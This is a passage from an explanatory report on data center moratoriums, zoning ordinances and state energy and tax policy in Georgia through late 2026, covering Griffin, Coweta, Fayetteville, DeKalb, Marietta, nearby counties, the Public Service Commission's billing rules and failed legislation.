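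Citizen Portal's *County manager and commissioners defend strict data center rules* reports that in October 2025, county officials said they would continue to use restrictions and zoning conditions in negotiations over individual projects. A developer barred from building in Griffin might therefore have gone a few miles into the county and faced demanding conditions but no known moratorium.

Pike County, to the south, and Lamar County, to the southeast, had both adopted moratoriums in September 2025. Pike wanted to understand how it could accommodate data centers. Lamar acted after learning that Amazon Web Services had bought about 985 acres there for about $270 million. Lamar's industrial and commercial zoning needed updating. *Georgia Moratoria* gives no confirmed length for either county's moratorium, and their status was unclear as of April 2026.

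Amazon's purchase showed that a major data center company would spend heavily near Griffin. Other developers might follow, especially if the project brought new power lines or fiber to the area. They might also see Griffin as an alternative while Lamar and Pike were not accepting applications. Either possibility would have given the city a reason to write rules before it received a formal proposal.

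### From the vote to the new rules

Griffin planned to adopt a data center ordinance before its moratorium ended. The 2026 goals that the City of Griffin (2026) presented on February 24 called for final work on the ordinance in March, a presentation to the commission in April, and adoption by June 30. The utilities and telecom departments were to help planning staff prepare the draft, which made sense because any limit on a data center's size or cooling would also affect what the city could sell.

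The commission discussed the proposal on April 28, as planned. It would require special use permits and set environmental and operating standards, according to Govly's *City of Griffin Board of Commissioners' Workshop April 28, 2026* (2026). It would also provide for development agreements, which are contracts between a developer and a local government. In such a contract, Griffin could require a company to pay for a substation or guarantee a minimum electricity purchase. Those terms would be awkward to write into a zoning code for every project.

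Four weeks later, on May 26, the commission took up the amendments at a meeting that included several public hearings. Four weeks was enough time for the city to advertise a zoning hearing as state law requires. Govly's *City of Griffin Board of Commissioners' Meeting May 26, 2026* (2026) refers to "discussions and approvals" of zoning matters, including the data center rules, but leaves unclear whether the commission gave those rules final approval. Because UDC amendments in Griffin require more than one reading, the commission may have approved only the first reading that night.

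Govly's accounts of the April and May meetings mention data centers but not cryptocurrency mining. If the new rules leave mining out, then after the moratorium ends it would again be a use that the code does not specifically allow, and the city would have closed only part of the gap it identified in January.

The May 26 meeting is the last confirmed step on the ordinance. The commission met again on June 9 and June 23 and could have taken a final vote at either meeting before the city's deadline. It also held a special meeting on July 9, three days before the moratorium was due to end, according to GatherGov's *Griffin, Georgia Development News* (2026). As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the commission adopted the rules, extended the moratorium or let it expire.

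If Griffin adopted new rules by June 30, it finished within its original 180 days, while Roswell was on its second extension. If the moratorium expired first, developers could apply again under a code that still had no standards for their projects. Any new rules may soon change, because the city also planned to begin rewriting the whole UDC in 2026, with meetings scheduled through the end of December.

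## What other metro Atlanta pauses led to

Roswell and Griffin joined a wave of moratoriums that had begun ten months earlier. Several of the other cities and counties have since decided what should follow their pauses, with outcomes ranging from approving a 900 MW campus to banning data centers altogether.

### How the moratoriums spread

Douglas County, west of Atlanta, passed a moratorium of up to 90 days in March 2025. The county had several pending proposals and needed to update its comprehensive plan and development code, according to *Georgia Moratoria*. Coweta County followed in May and DeKalb County in the summer. Six more local governments passed moratoriums in September 2025, and ten did so in January and February 2026, including Roswell and Griffin.

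By late April 2026 the inventory listed 24 moratoriums in Georgia, 14 of them in force. The count of 14 is less reliable than the total. It leaves out Roswell's moratorium, which the council had extended, and Newton County's, which is marked as replaced even though the inventory's own notes show it running until October 7. It also includes three moratoriums, in Lamar, Pike and Monroe counties, whose status was unconfirmed. The correct number in force was probably between 13 and 16.

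For at least seven of the 24, including Roswell and Griffin, the inventory found no specific project behind the pause. Other places were reacting to one, such as Troup County, on the Alabama line, which paused after a company proposed Project West, a $9.7 billion campus that would draw nearly 600 MW. In Monroe County, in central Georgia, residents objected to a campus near the city of Forsyth. Forsyth has since annexed the site, so a county moratorium no longer covers it.

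More pauses followed in the summer of 2026. Milton, Marietta, Cherokee County and Chamblee, a small city in DeKalb County, all acted between June 15 and July 21, and Chamblee's moratorium was for 180 days, Rough Draft Atlanta (2026) reported. Farther south, Adel adopted a resolution for a 180-day moratorium on July 6, which the river conservation group WWALS reproduced in *Adel, GA, Datacenter Moratorium 2026-07-06* (2026). Warner Robins, near Macon, paused applications for six months on July 20 after residents raised concerns about AI and its use of resources, according to the Houston Home Journal's *Warner Robins Council approves data center moratorium for six months*. Savannah adopted a pause in August.

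The inventory also omits a moratorium in Rockdale County, east of Atlanta, which the county extended to September 8, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *New data center applications paused in Rockdale County*. Counting these eight, at least 32 local governments in Georgia have paused data centers.

That total doesn't show how many pauses are in force now, because many of the early ones were due to end by the fall. But extensions are common. On December 1, Bulloch County's commissioners voted 3 to 0 to add six months to a moratorium that began in February, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026).

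### Coweta County wrote rules, then approved Project Sail

Coweta County faced two large data center proposals when it passed its 180-day moratorium in May 2025. Project Peach was a roughly $1 billion campus on 320 acres, and Project Sail was the 829-acre campus used in the earlier power density comparisons with Roswell. Residents had also petitioned the county, which had no countywide standards for data centers.

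The moratorium expired on November 3, but the commissioners did not adopt a permanent ordinance until December 16. A developer who filed a complete permit application during those six weeks could have claimed a right to review under the old code. Project Sail could not have done this, because its land was in a Rural Conservation district and the developer needed a vote to rezone it.

On April 7, 2026, the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to rezone the land for industry, with 17 conditions. Project Sail would have nine buildings with nearly three times the floor space of Lenox Square, a large Atlanta mall, according to the AJC's *Coweta votes to turn this 800-acre forest into $17B data center campus* (2026). At full power it would use as much electricity as 585,000 homes, by Johnson and Benoit's measure.

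Supporters argued mainly that the project would bring jobs and tax revenue. They said that pouring so much concrete would give construction crews steady work, and the original developer, Atlas, projected more than $1 billion a year in local taxes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that this estimate was wrong. The property company Prologis now projects about $100 million a year.

A rough calculation could have caught the error. Georgia taxes property on 40% of its value, so a $17 billion campus would have a taxable value of $6.8 billion. At the total tax rate behind Roswell's staff comparison, about $31 per $1,000, the campus would pay about $212 million a year when new. Raising $1 billion would take a rate nearly five times as high. The Prologis projection is about half of $212 million, and a lower local rate, a tax break or aging servers could explain the difference.

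Chad Caldwell, who runs a paving company, told the AJC that even half the projected revenue would be a tremendous amount. His industry stands to gain from large construction projects, but his point about the revenue is sound. Half of $100 million would still be more than $300 a year for each of the county's roughly 150,000 residents. In Roswell, the data center in the staff's comparison would bring the city about $11 a year per household.

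The moratorium's effect is hard to determine. Even without it, the commissioners could have refused to rezone the land, and a single changed vote would have stopped the project. The pause probably mattered more for the terms of approval, because it gave the county time to write standards before judging a campus of that size. A moratorium would matter most on land already zoned for industry, where a developer might not need the commissioners' approval.

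### Fayetteville banned data centers within five weeks

Fayetteville, the seat of Fayette County, south of Atlanta, moved much faster. On January 27, 2026, its planning and zoning commission rejected a data center that the developer Crow Holdings had proposed along Highway 85. Two days later, the city council unanimously passed a 90-day moratorium. By March 5, the council had replaced it with an ordinance banning new data centers in every zoning district. Crow Holdings had appealed to the council but withdrew its appeal on March 18.

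*Georgia Moratoria* is the source for this sequence. Its error about Roswell is a reason for caution, but for the ban it cites the ordinance number and Fayetteville's own page of answers about data centers.

Fayetteville banned data centers, which Griffin's commissioners had said in January a city could not do. Nobody is known to have challenged the ban in court, so it is unclear which city was right. The ban would be hardest to defend on industrial land far from homes, where a data center might make no more noise or traffic than nearby factories. A city that allowed data centers on even a few such sites would have a stronger case for excluding them elsewhere.

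Fayetteville's ban had roughly the same effect as Roswell's code, which already prohibited data centers by not listing them. Fayetteville's wording is safer because it names data centers, so a developer there can't easily argue that one is an office or a warehouse.

Local governments that finish their reviews seem to rarely ban data centers. Athens-Clarke County, east of the Atlanta region, replaced its moratorium in April 2026 with rules that allow data centers in heavy industrial zones if they use closed-loop cooling. Social Circle and Coweta County also decided to allow them with conditions.

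### DeKalb County rejected its own rules

DeKalb County has neither allowed nor banned data centers. Its first pause, in summer 2025, was for 100 days. The commissioners extended it in October to December 16, and on that date they added six months, as the AJC's *DeKalb extends data center moratorium 6 months* (2025) reported. Residents worried about a proposed campus of about one million square feet on 95 acres at Ellenwood, in the county's southwest.

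At a town hall that December, Commissioner Ted Terry said the county could not legally make the moratorium permanent because of "constitutional issues," the AJC (2025) reported. But he wanted longer extensions than most of his colleagues did. On June 9, 2026, Terry proposed another year and Commissioner Michelle Long Spears proposed nine months, according to *DeKalb County Commission extends data center moratorium* (2026) by WABE, Atlanta's public radio station. The county attorney advised the commissioners to ask staff how much time they needed to finish the rules. This was sensible, because a pause is easier to defend as temporary if its length matches the time the work requires. The commissioners voted 5 to 2 to extend the moratorium by 100 days, to September 30, when it would have lasted nearly 15 months.

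Staff had written four drafts by then. The last one, dated June 18, limited data centers mainly to industrial areas, required a special permit for most of them, and capped campuses at one million square feet. Williams and WABE both reported that it raised the minimum distance from homes to 750 feet, but according to DeKalb County's own summary, the draft kept the distance from residential land at 500 feet and applied the 750 feet to parks and trails. It also allowed 300 feet where a major road runs along the property line, where traffic would mask some of a data center's hum.

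Two details from DeKalb's rejected draft could improve Roswell's. DeKalb's draft would have required sound readings on both the usual A-weighted scale and the C-weighted scale, which counts most low-pitched sound. It would also have allowed a server room as an accessory use if the room took up no more than 10% of a building's floor area, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026). A large hospital could meet that limit more easily than Roswell's limit of 2,000 square feet.

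At least a dozen residents spoke against the draft at the commission's meeting on June 23, and nobody spoke for it or for data centers. They objected to the use of water and power, to emissions, and to AI itself. Jonathan Holle, an organizer for the Atlanta Democratic Socialists of America, said that AI exists to watch people and take their jobs. Another opponent, Gina Mangham, said residents did not want data centers in DeKalb, "period." Several speakers also complained that the county had published the draft less than a week earlier.

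A zoning code can address some of these objections, such as those about noise, water use and distance from homes. A distance rule would do nothing about surveillance or lost jobs, so a resident who opposes AI on those grounds has no reason to accept any version of the rules. The complaint about timing was easier to resolve, and the commissioners at first tried to do so by postponing the decision to August 11.

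Three commissioners argued for adopting rules. LaDena Bolton said that data centers "do not exist in our code" and that the county had to define them before it could refuse one. Reginald Wells, who runs the county's water department, said that the county would never let a development deplete its water supply and that developers would pay for any needed water and sewer upgrades. Terry cited an Arizona State University study that found measurable warming in neighborhoods next to data centers. That warming could be slight, so the county would need to know its size before writing a rule about it.

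Late that afternoon, Commissioners Mereda Davis Johnson and Robert Patrick reopened the matter. The commission rejected the draft unanimously, with Bolton and the other two supporters of the amendment voting against it within hours of defending it. Davis Johnson said only that she and the public wanted this.

Bolton's argument was only partly right. Roswell's code prohibited data centers without defining them, but a definition makes a prohibition harder to argue around. If Terry is right that a moratorium can't be permanent, data center opponents in DeKalb will eventually need an ordinance too, even if it contains only a ban like Fayetteville's.

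On July 2, DeKalb County said it hoped the staff's work would form the basis of future rules. It is unclear whether the commissioners extended the moratorium again before September 30. On November 12, 95.5 WSB named DeKalb among the communities that had paused data centers, but did not say whether the pause was still in force. If the moratorium lapsed, developers could apply under a code with none of the protections in the four drafts.

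### Marietta exempted the project that caused the protests

Marietta, a city in Cobb County, passed its moratorium during a fight over one proposed data center. Prime Storage, a self-storage company, wanted to put the 18 MW facility in part of its 90,000-square-foot building at 1155 Powers Ferry Place, near Interstate 75. The land was zoned for retail, so the company asked the city to add a "data infrastructure facility" to the site's permitted uses, according to the city's *Rezoning Application Analysis* (2026). The planning commission voted 4 to 3 to recommend approval, according to the Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Proposed data center on Powers Ferry Place in Marietta faces backlash* (2026).

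On July 8, so many opponents came to the council meeting that some had to watch from outside the chamber. The council unanimously passed a moratorium through December 31, but exempted the Powers Ferry Place application and a site on Bells Ferry Road where zoning already allowed a data center. East Cobb News reported that these were the two sites residents had been protesting. About two hours later, the council voted 7 to 0 to postpone the Prime Storage decision until August because Councilwoman Cheryl Richardson wanted to hear from a sound engineer.

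The city probably did not have to exempt Prime Storage. A rezoning request is for something the existing rules do not allow, and it is not among the four grounds for a vested right that the Court of Appeals listed in *Carson*. The exemption on Bells Ferry Road was easier to justify, because a landowner there might have relied on an earlier approval.

Chuck Clay, a former state senator representing Prime Storage, argued that Marietta's utility had power to sell and that the project would bring in millions of dollars. That is easy to believe if he meant sales revenue, since the data center would use about 158 million kWh a year at full power. A $2 million profit would require a margin of about 1.3 cents per kWh. The company also promised closed-loop cooling, enclosed generators, a sound barrier, and noise limits of 60 decibels by day and 50 at night, according to the Atlanta Community Press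 Collective's *Marietta City Council tables approval of new data center* (2026). The night limit matches the one in Roswell's draft, but the day limit would let the equipment sound about twice as loud as Roswell's would.

Opponents doubted that the promises addressed every problem. Chris Conley, a former NFL player who lives less than four miles away and has a daughter with a respiratory condition, cited concerns about air pollution, noise, water contamination and higher electricity rates. Conley would not hear the fans at that distance, but people in the hotels and apartment buildings beside the site had more reason to object to noise. The generators' exhaust is also a fair concern for people nearby, and closed-loop cooling does not reduce it.

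Sam Foster, who ran for mayor in 2025, thought Prime Storage had kept the project small to avoid the opposition that larger ones attract. The company's motive is unknown, but a small building can use a lot of power. The data center would take up about 40% of the building, or 36,000 square feet. That is 2,000 square feet per megawatt, compared with the figure of about 6,700 that Roswell's staff assumed. At Prime Storage's density, a 100,000-square-foot building, the largest that Roswell's draft allows, would draw 50 MW instead of 15. This is a good reason for Roswell to limit power as well as floor area.

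The council approved the project 5 to 2 on August 12, according to WSB-TV. East Cobb News' *Marietta City Council approves data center off Delk Road* reported that the conditions included an independent sound study, constant monitoring of the site, and a promise by Prime Storage not to build data centers at its other Marietta properties. That promise partly addresses Foster's point, but it applies only to Prime Storage.

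### Marietta considered ending its moratorium

In November, Marietta considered ending its moratorium early and replacing it with rules that would have allowed data centers only in heavily industrial areas and only with a special land use permit. The rules would have excluded a site like Prime Storage's, which the council had approved three months earlier.

Mayor Steve Tumlin told 95.5 WSB that the city wanted to define data centers "so we can move on." He considered the largest ones out of the question because the city's utility could never supply 250 to 500 MW. Under the proposal, an applicant would have to prove to the council that a data center would not endanger neighboring residents, including hotel guests. Tumlin expected the council's discretion to make approval harder.

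That could be true politically, but local governments in Georgia have lost permit cases in court because their discretion was open-ended. A rule that a data center must not "endanger" its neighbors would be easier to defend if it included numerical standards for noise and distance, like those in Roswell's draft.

On November 12, the council tabled the proposal it was due to vote on that day and unanimously extended the moratorium through December 31, 2027. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city extends data center moratorium through end of 2027* (2026) confirms both decisions. Residents thanked the council but criticized it for not consulting them sooner, according to 95.5 WSB's *Marietta City Council unanimously extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026). One councilmember called it a matter of public trust and said people who feel unrepresented get angry whether or not a decision would benefit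 them.

The Prime Storage approval probably made that trust harder to win. Residents had seen the council announce a moratorium and then approve the project they opposed, so they had little reason to believe that stricter zoning would protect them once the moratorium ended.

If Marietta's pause runs to the end of 2027, it will have lasted almost 18 months, about twice as long as Roswell's after its second extension. Marietta's officials say they need time to gather information and hear from residents. A developer could answer that the city already had a draft ready for a vote in November 2026 and did not need another year to write one. Georgia law sets no fixed limit, but a moratorium looks more like a permanent ban the longer it outlasts the work that justified it.

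### Cobb, Cherokee and Milton are still reviewing their codes

Roswell borders Milton and unincorporated parts of Cobb and Cherokee counties. All three governments have extended their moratoriums, and none is known to have adopted permanent rules.

| | Start | Original length | Extensions | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb County | February 24, 2026 | Up to 180 days | Six months, to February 24, 2027 | Staff have briefed commissioners on new rules, with no date for a vote |
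| Cherokee County | July 21, 2026 | 30 days | 180 days, to mid-February 2027 | Staff are researching the county's first data center rules |
| Milton | June 15, 2026 | 30 days | A short one on July 6, then up to 180 days, to January 2027 | Staff are reviewing the code |

Cobb faces the greatest risk if its moratorium lapses. The county's code dates from 1972 and does not mention data centers. County officials consider them most similar to a private utility or a warehouse, and the code allows both by right in light and heavy industrial districts, East Cobb News reported in August. A developer could get a permit there without a vote by the commissioners. Nobody had formally proposed a data center in unincorporated Cobb by then, so the county could still change the code before anyone could claim a vested right.

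Roswell faced a similar argument about offices, but it could rely on its rule against unlisted uses. Cobb's own officials have put in writing the comparison a developer would want to make, so the county would find it awkward to deny later.

When Cherokee County commissioners passed a 30-day moratorium in July, they also scheduled a public hearing on extending it, according to WSB-TV's *30-day data center moratorium approved by Cherokee County commission* (2026). They extended it on August 18, when the county had no pending applications, according to WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026).

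Milton took the same approach. Its council passed the short extension on July 6 to allow time for public notice and a hearing, according to the City of Milton's *Council set to vote on another extension of data center moratorium* (2026). Two residents spoke at the July 20 hearing, and the council then unanimously approved the longer extension. The council can end the pause early if staff finish their review, according to the city.

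This sequence worked for Forsyth County in *Carson*. It gives Cherokee and Milton a stronger legal position than Roswell would have if it extended its moratorium without a hearing.

The three pauses are due to end within about six weeks of each other, from Milton's in mid-January 2027 to Cobb's on February 24. Until then, developers have few places to apply in that part of the region. If Roswell's moratorium lapses before then, the city might get inquiries that would otherwise have gone to its neighbors, but its code would still prohibit data centers unless the council had adopted the new rules.

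## What the state of Georgia decided and left undecided

A city can refuse a data center, but it can't prevent its residents' electric bills from including the cost of serving data centers elsewhere. The Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC), a panel of five elected officials, regulates Georgia Power's rates and decides whether the company may add power plants. The General Assembly sets state taxes. The commission has no authority over where data centers are built, according to its *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025). A Roswell resident would therefore take a concern about noise to the city council and a concern about rates to the PSC.

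### The billing rule for customers above 100 MW

The Georgia Public Service Commission voted unanimously on January 23, 2025, to let Georgia Power set special terms for new customers that use more than 100 MW, according to its *PSC Approves Rule to Allow New Power Usage Terms for Data Centers* (2025). A later order gives January 28, 2025, which is probably the date of the written decision. Roswell's staff report dated the rule January 22, 2026, about a year too late. The rule was almost a year old when Roswell began its moratorium.

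Under the rule, Georgia Power can charge a data center for the power plants, transmission lines and distribution equipment needed to serve it, as well as the equipment at its site. The utility can collect these charges as construction progresses. Contracts can last 15 years instead of five.

The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order on Georgia Power Company’s Revision to Rules and Regulations*, from April 2025, explains how the minimum bill works. In each billing period, the customer pays the normal rate or the minimum, whichever is higher. A customer who leaves early owes the minimum for the rest of the contract. If the minimum were $5 million a month and a data center closed after five years of a 15-year contract, its owner would owe $600 million. The contracts also have collateral provisions, which matter if the owner goes bankrupt.

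When the commissioners approved this system, their staff had seen the method for setting minimum bills but not a calculation they could replicate. The staff considered the method reasonable in concept but could not tell whether the amounts would be high enough. The staff can object to each contract within 30 days of its filing. The contract takes effect if they don't object, or if they do and the commissioners don't act within another 30 days. A contract for a very large data center can therefore take effect without a vote by any elected official.

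OpenAI's project in Effingham County, which needs about as much power as three large nuclear reactors produce, went through this process. Commission staff approved its power contract in August 2026 and added some protections for other customers (Kann and Swartz, *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*, 2026). But the public version of the contract was entirely redacted, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator* (2026), so residents can't check whether the minimum bill would cover the cost of serving the project.

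The 100 MW threshold also excludes every data center that Roswell's draft would allow, even one as power-dense as Marietta's Prime Storage project. Ten 50 MW data centers could require as much new generation as one 500 MW data center, but Georgia Power could not use the rule to charge any of them unless they were on adjoining land and belonged to the same customer.

In Griffin, the 200 MW project reported at High Falls Road would meet the rule's size threshold, but the rule covers only Georgia Power's customers. If Griffin Power supplied the project, the city would have to write its own protections into the contract.

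### New power plants and the rate freeze

In July 2025 the Georgia Public Service Commission froze Georgia Power's base rates through 2028. Bills can still rise because the company recovers fuel and storm costs separately, according to the commission's *2025 Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025). State Senator Elena Parent, an Atlanta Democrat, called the promise of a freeze disingenuous for that reason, the Georgia Recorder (2026) reported. But in June 2026, regulators and the company agreed to lower near-term costs slightly, according to *Georgia Power Rates Dip, But the Savings Aren’t Likely to Last* (Krugman, 2026).

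The larger decision came on December 19, 2025, when the commissioners voted 5 to 0 to let Georgia Power add 9,885 MW of capacity, mostly for data centers and other large customers. That was a 45% increase over the company's existing capacity of about 22,000 MW. Construction will cost an estimated $16.5 billion, but customers could pay $50 billion to $60 billion over several decades, according to the law firm Perkins Coie in *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power’s Major Generation Expansion*.

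The commission's staff had worried that Georgia Power lacked signed contracts for all the data centers it expected to serve. Under the settlement, Georgia Power agreed to cover the risk of unneeded plants from 2029 through 2031. Staff said that if demand fell short, the company would have to drop wholesale power purchases, close its least efficient plants and look for other customers, according to Amy's *Georgia Regulators Approve Huge Electric Generation Increase for Data Centers*.

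Commission chairman Jason Shaw said that data centers or Georgia Power, not existing customers, would pay for the new infrastructure. That is a strong claim, since the guarantee lasts only three years. The commission can cancel an unneeded plant, but canceling it saves much less money once Georgia Power has built it.

The settlement also promises $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical household's bill, starting in 2029. This means that bills will rise less than they otherwise would, not necessarily that they will fall (AJC, 2026). The $8.50 is about a fifth of the $43 a month that six earlier rate increases added. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, objected that Georgia Power's model charges new large customers for only part of the new plants. Charging them for everything might not be fair either, since other customers will use some of the power, but the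 promised relief depends heavily on how the company divides its costs.

### The bills that failed

In January 2026, Georgia lawmakers brought data center proposals on taxes, electric bills, secrecy and construction. Axios' *Data center fight hits Georgia politics* (2026) reported that roughly 20 failed. Four of the bills in the debate passed at least one chamber, and one became law after legislators had turned it into a different measure.

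| Bill | Main data center proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 476 | End the sales tax exemption to help pay for income tax cuts | Passed the Senate, 32 to 18; not enacted with the repeal |
| SB 410 | End the exemption for new data centers and set contract terms for large power users | Passed the Senate, 32 to 21; died in the House |
| HB 134 | End the exemption | Became law without the repeal |
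| HB 1063 | Require contracts that protect other customers from data centers' power costs | Passed the House; died in the Senate |
| HB 1012 | Pause new data centers until March 1, 2027 | Died in the House |
| HB 1059 | Pause new data centers through 2028 and study their effects | Died in the House |

The governor signed HB 134 on May 6, according to BillSponsor's *Georgia House Bill 134*. By then the bill extended tax credits to forestry and biofuel manufacturers, according to the Metro Atlanta Chamber's *2026 Sine Die Report* (2026), so its final status alone could mislead readers.

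Legislators also failed to pass bills that would have required companies to disclose their water and electricity use and barred local governments from signing nondisclosure agreements about it, according to Inside Climate News' *Bills to Protect Ratepayers From Data Centers Fail in Georgia Legislature*. Roswell's draft asks developers for water and energy plans, but a city can't require that information from a project in the next county.

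### The sales tax exemption

Since July 2018, Georgia has exempted equipment for qualifying data centers from sales tax. The exemption expires on December 31, 2031, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The state estimates the cost to state and local governments at about $2.5 billion in fiscal year 2026 and $3 billion in 2027. At a combined sales tax rate of 7% or 8%, the 2026 figure implies that data centers bought more than $30 billion of equipment that year.

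The cost has grown much faster than the state expected. In January, the Georgia Recorder (2026) reported on an audit projecting that the state's own loss could reach $800 million a year by 2030. The state's sales tax is 4%, so its share of the $2.5 billion would be roughly half, which is already well above the 2030 projection.

Supporters of repeal argued that the state was paying for projects it would mostly have attracted anyway, as the state's own estimate of 70% suggests. The audit counted just under 1,900 permanent data center jobs in 2025, so the state and local governments are giving up about $1.3 million a year for each job. That figure leaves out construction workers and the property tax that data centers pay, but it is still very high.

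Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition told the AJC that the bills would have discouraged investment and signaled that "Georgia is closed for business." If 30% of the projects did depend on the exemption, ending it would cost some cities and counties a lot of property tax. The state loses sales tax on every qualifying project, including those that would have come anyway, while the city or county that gets a project collects property tax. A mayor hoping to cut homeowners' taxes could therefore reasonably support an exemption that is a bad deal for the state.

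Local governments lose sales tax too, and Roswell's council can't choose to collect it. If the $182 million of equipment in Roswell's 80,000-square-foot example qualified for the exemption, a 3% local tax on it would come to about $5.5 million. The county, schools and other bodies would share that money, and it would come in only when the operator bought servers.

In 2024, Governor Brian Kemp vetoed a pause in the exemption, arguing that it would undermine investments companies had already made, the AJC (2026) reported. The Georgia General Assembly's *Substitute to SB 410* (2026) addressed that objection by letting companies keep using certificates they already held. But the state would have recovered little money at first, because projects already under way would have stayed exempt.

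The SB 410 substitute would also have repealed a separate exemption for computer equipment. Technology companies that spend at least $15 million a year on such equipment pay 10% of the state sales tax on the first $15 million and nothing on the rest, according to *Computer equipment tax break yields little return for Georgia* (Tagami, 2026). A company buying $182 million of servers would owe the state $60,000 under this exemption, instead of about $7.3 million.

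That exemption expires in 2028, but researchers concluded that if legislators extended it and let the data center exemption lapse, data centers would switch to it. A later proposal, the Georgia General Assembly's *Substitute to HB 186* (2026), targeted only the data center exemption, so it would have left the other one available to data centers.

The House ended the session by approving smaller tax cuts without the repeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push* (2026).

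### Who pays for the power

HB 1063 would have set requirements for utilities' contracts with data centers. The PSC's rule already does some of this, but future commissioners can weaken the rule without the legislature. The Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Next Chapter of Data Center Policy in Georgia* describes a choice between a durable law and a commission that can adjust as forecasts change. A law could combine the two by setting a minimum level of protection and letting the commission go further.

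The Center Square's *Georgia lawmakers greenlight data center bill* reported that the Data Center Coalition said it agreed with the bill's intent and with the PSC's rule. The coalition and Georgia Power strongly opposed a stricter proposal, Senate Bill 34, by Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican from Rome. The original version would have barred Georgia Power from charging residential customers for any of the costs of serving data centers. A committee replaced it with language the company and the coalition preferred. When Hufstetler tried to restore the original on the Senate floor, the chamber adjourned before a vote.

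Georgia Power says that large users pay more so that households pay less. Liz Coyle, who directs the consumer group Georgia Watch, says households are still exposed if the data centers don't arrive. Coyle's argument is the stronger one after 2031, when Georgia Power's guarantee ends. Hufstetler's original bill would have protected households more fully, but the commission would still have had to decide which costs data centers cause, because every customer draws power from the same grid.

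### The proposed statewide moratorium

Legislators proposed two statewide moratoriums of different lengths, so accounts differ on how long the pause would have lasted. Representative Ruwa Romman, a Democrat from Duluth who was running for governor, introduced HB 1012 on January 16, four days after Roswell's vote. The bill, co-sponsored by Representatives Ridley, Oliver and Frye, would have barred cities and counties from issuing permits for new data centers until March 1, 2027.

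Romman wanted to give governments time to write rules "before we permanently alter the landscape of our state," The Atlanta Voice reported. The Georgia Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill.

The ban in the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1012* (2026) would have started when the governor signed the bill. But the bill exempted permits issued before July 1, 2026, which would have given developers a strong reason to get permits before then. The pause would effectively have lasted eight months, less than Roswell's moratorium after its second extension.

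The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1059* (2026), sponsored by Representative Derrick Jackson and four colleagues, would have paused data center applications from July 1, 2026, through December 31, 2028. It would also have created a 14-member commission to study data centers for three years and recommend a statewide or model zoning ordinance. The commission's report would have been due by October 1, 2029, nine months after the pause ended, so cities would have had to reopen applications before they saw the recommendations.

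Neither bill came close to passing in the Republican-controlled legislature. The House took no action on HB 1012 after January 28, and the bill died when the session ended on April 2, according to BillTrack50's *GA HB1012* (2026). The local governments that later adopted pauses all had to rely on their own powers. The state's DRI review remained advisory, so a city that wanted binding limits on noise, water or location still had to write them itself.

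### What could change in 2027

The November 2026 elections changed who will make the next decisions. *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* (Swartz, 2026) reported that Democrats won the governorship, the state House and a majority on the Public Service Commission (PSC). Republicans still control the state Senate.

Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms campaigned on a statewide pause in data center construction. The Republican nominee, Rick Jackson, would have required each project to meet five conditions, including local support and payment of its full utility costs, according to Bunch (2026), in *Where they stand*. Hallas (2026) reported in *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms's anti-data center plan is dangerous for Georgia* that Kemp had argued in June that poor areas of Georgia were begging for data centers and the jobs they bring. His argument works better against a statewide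 pause than against local ones, because a city that wants a data center doesn't have to adopt a moratorium.

On December 6, Bottoms promised an executive order pausing tax incentives for data centers and said the legislature should repeal the sales tax exemption. The exemption is in a statute, so an executive order can't repeal it. According to *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms’ first big test* (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), she did not mention the construction pause, but aides said the commitment stood. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland has questioned whether a governor can impose a construction pause alone. Both failed moratorium bills relied on a section of the state constitution about the legislature's powers, which suggests that she would need a new law to impose one.

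Repeal looks much more likely than a moratorium. The Republican Senate voted for repeal twice in 2026. The obstacles were the House and the threat of another veto by Kemp. HB 1063, by contrast, passed the House but failed in the Senate.

The PSC's new majority takes office in January and can act without the legislature. The new Democratic members plan to challenge Georgia Power's gas plants, according to Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power’s data center gas*. They can raise the normal rates that data centers pay, but the 2025 order doesn't let them change the minimum bills in contracts already signed.

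The legislature returns on January 11, 2027. If its session again lasts until early April, any new law will probably come after the current moratoriums in Milton, Cherokee County and Cobb County have ended. Those governments would then have to finish their own rules or extend their moratoriums without knowing what the state will do.
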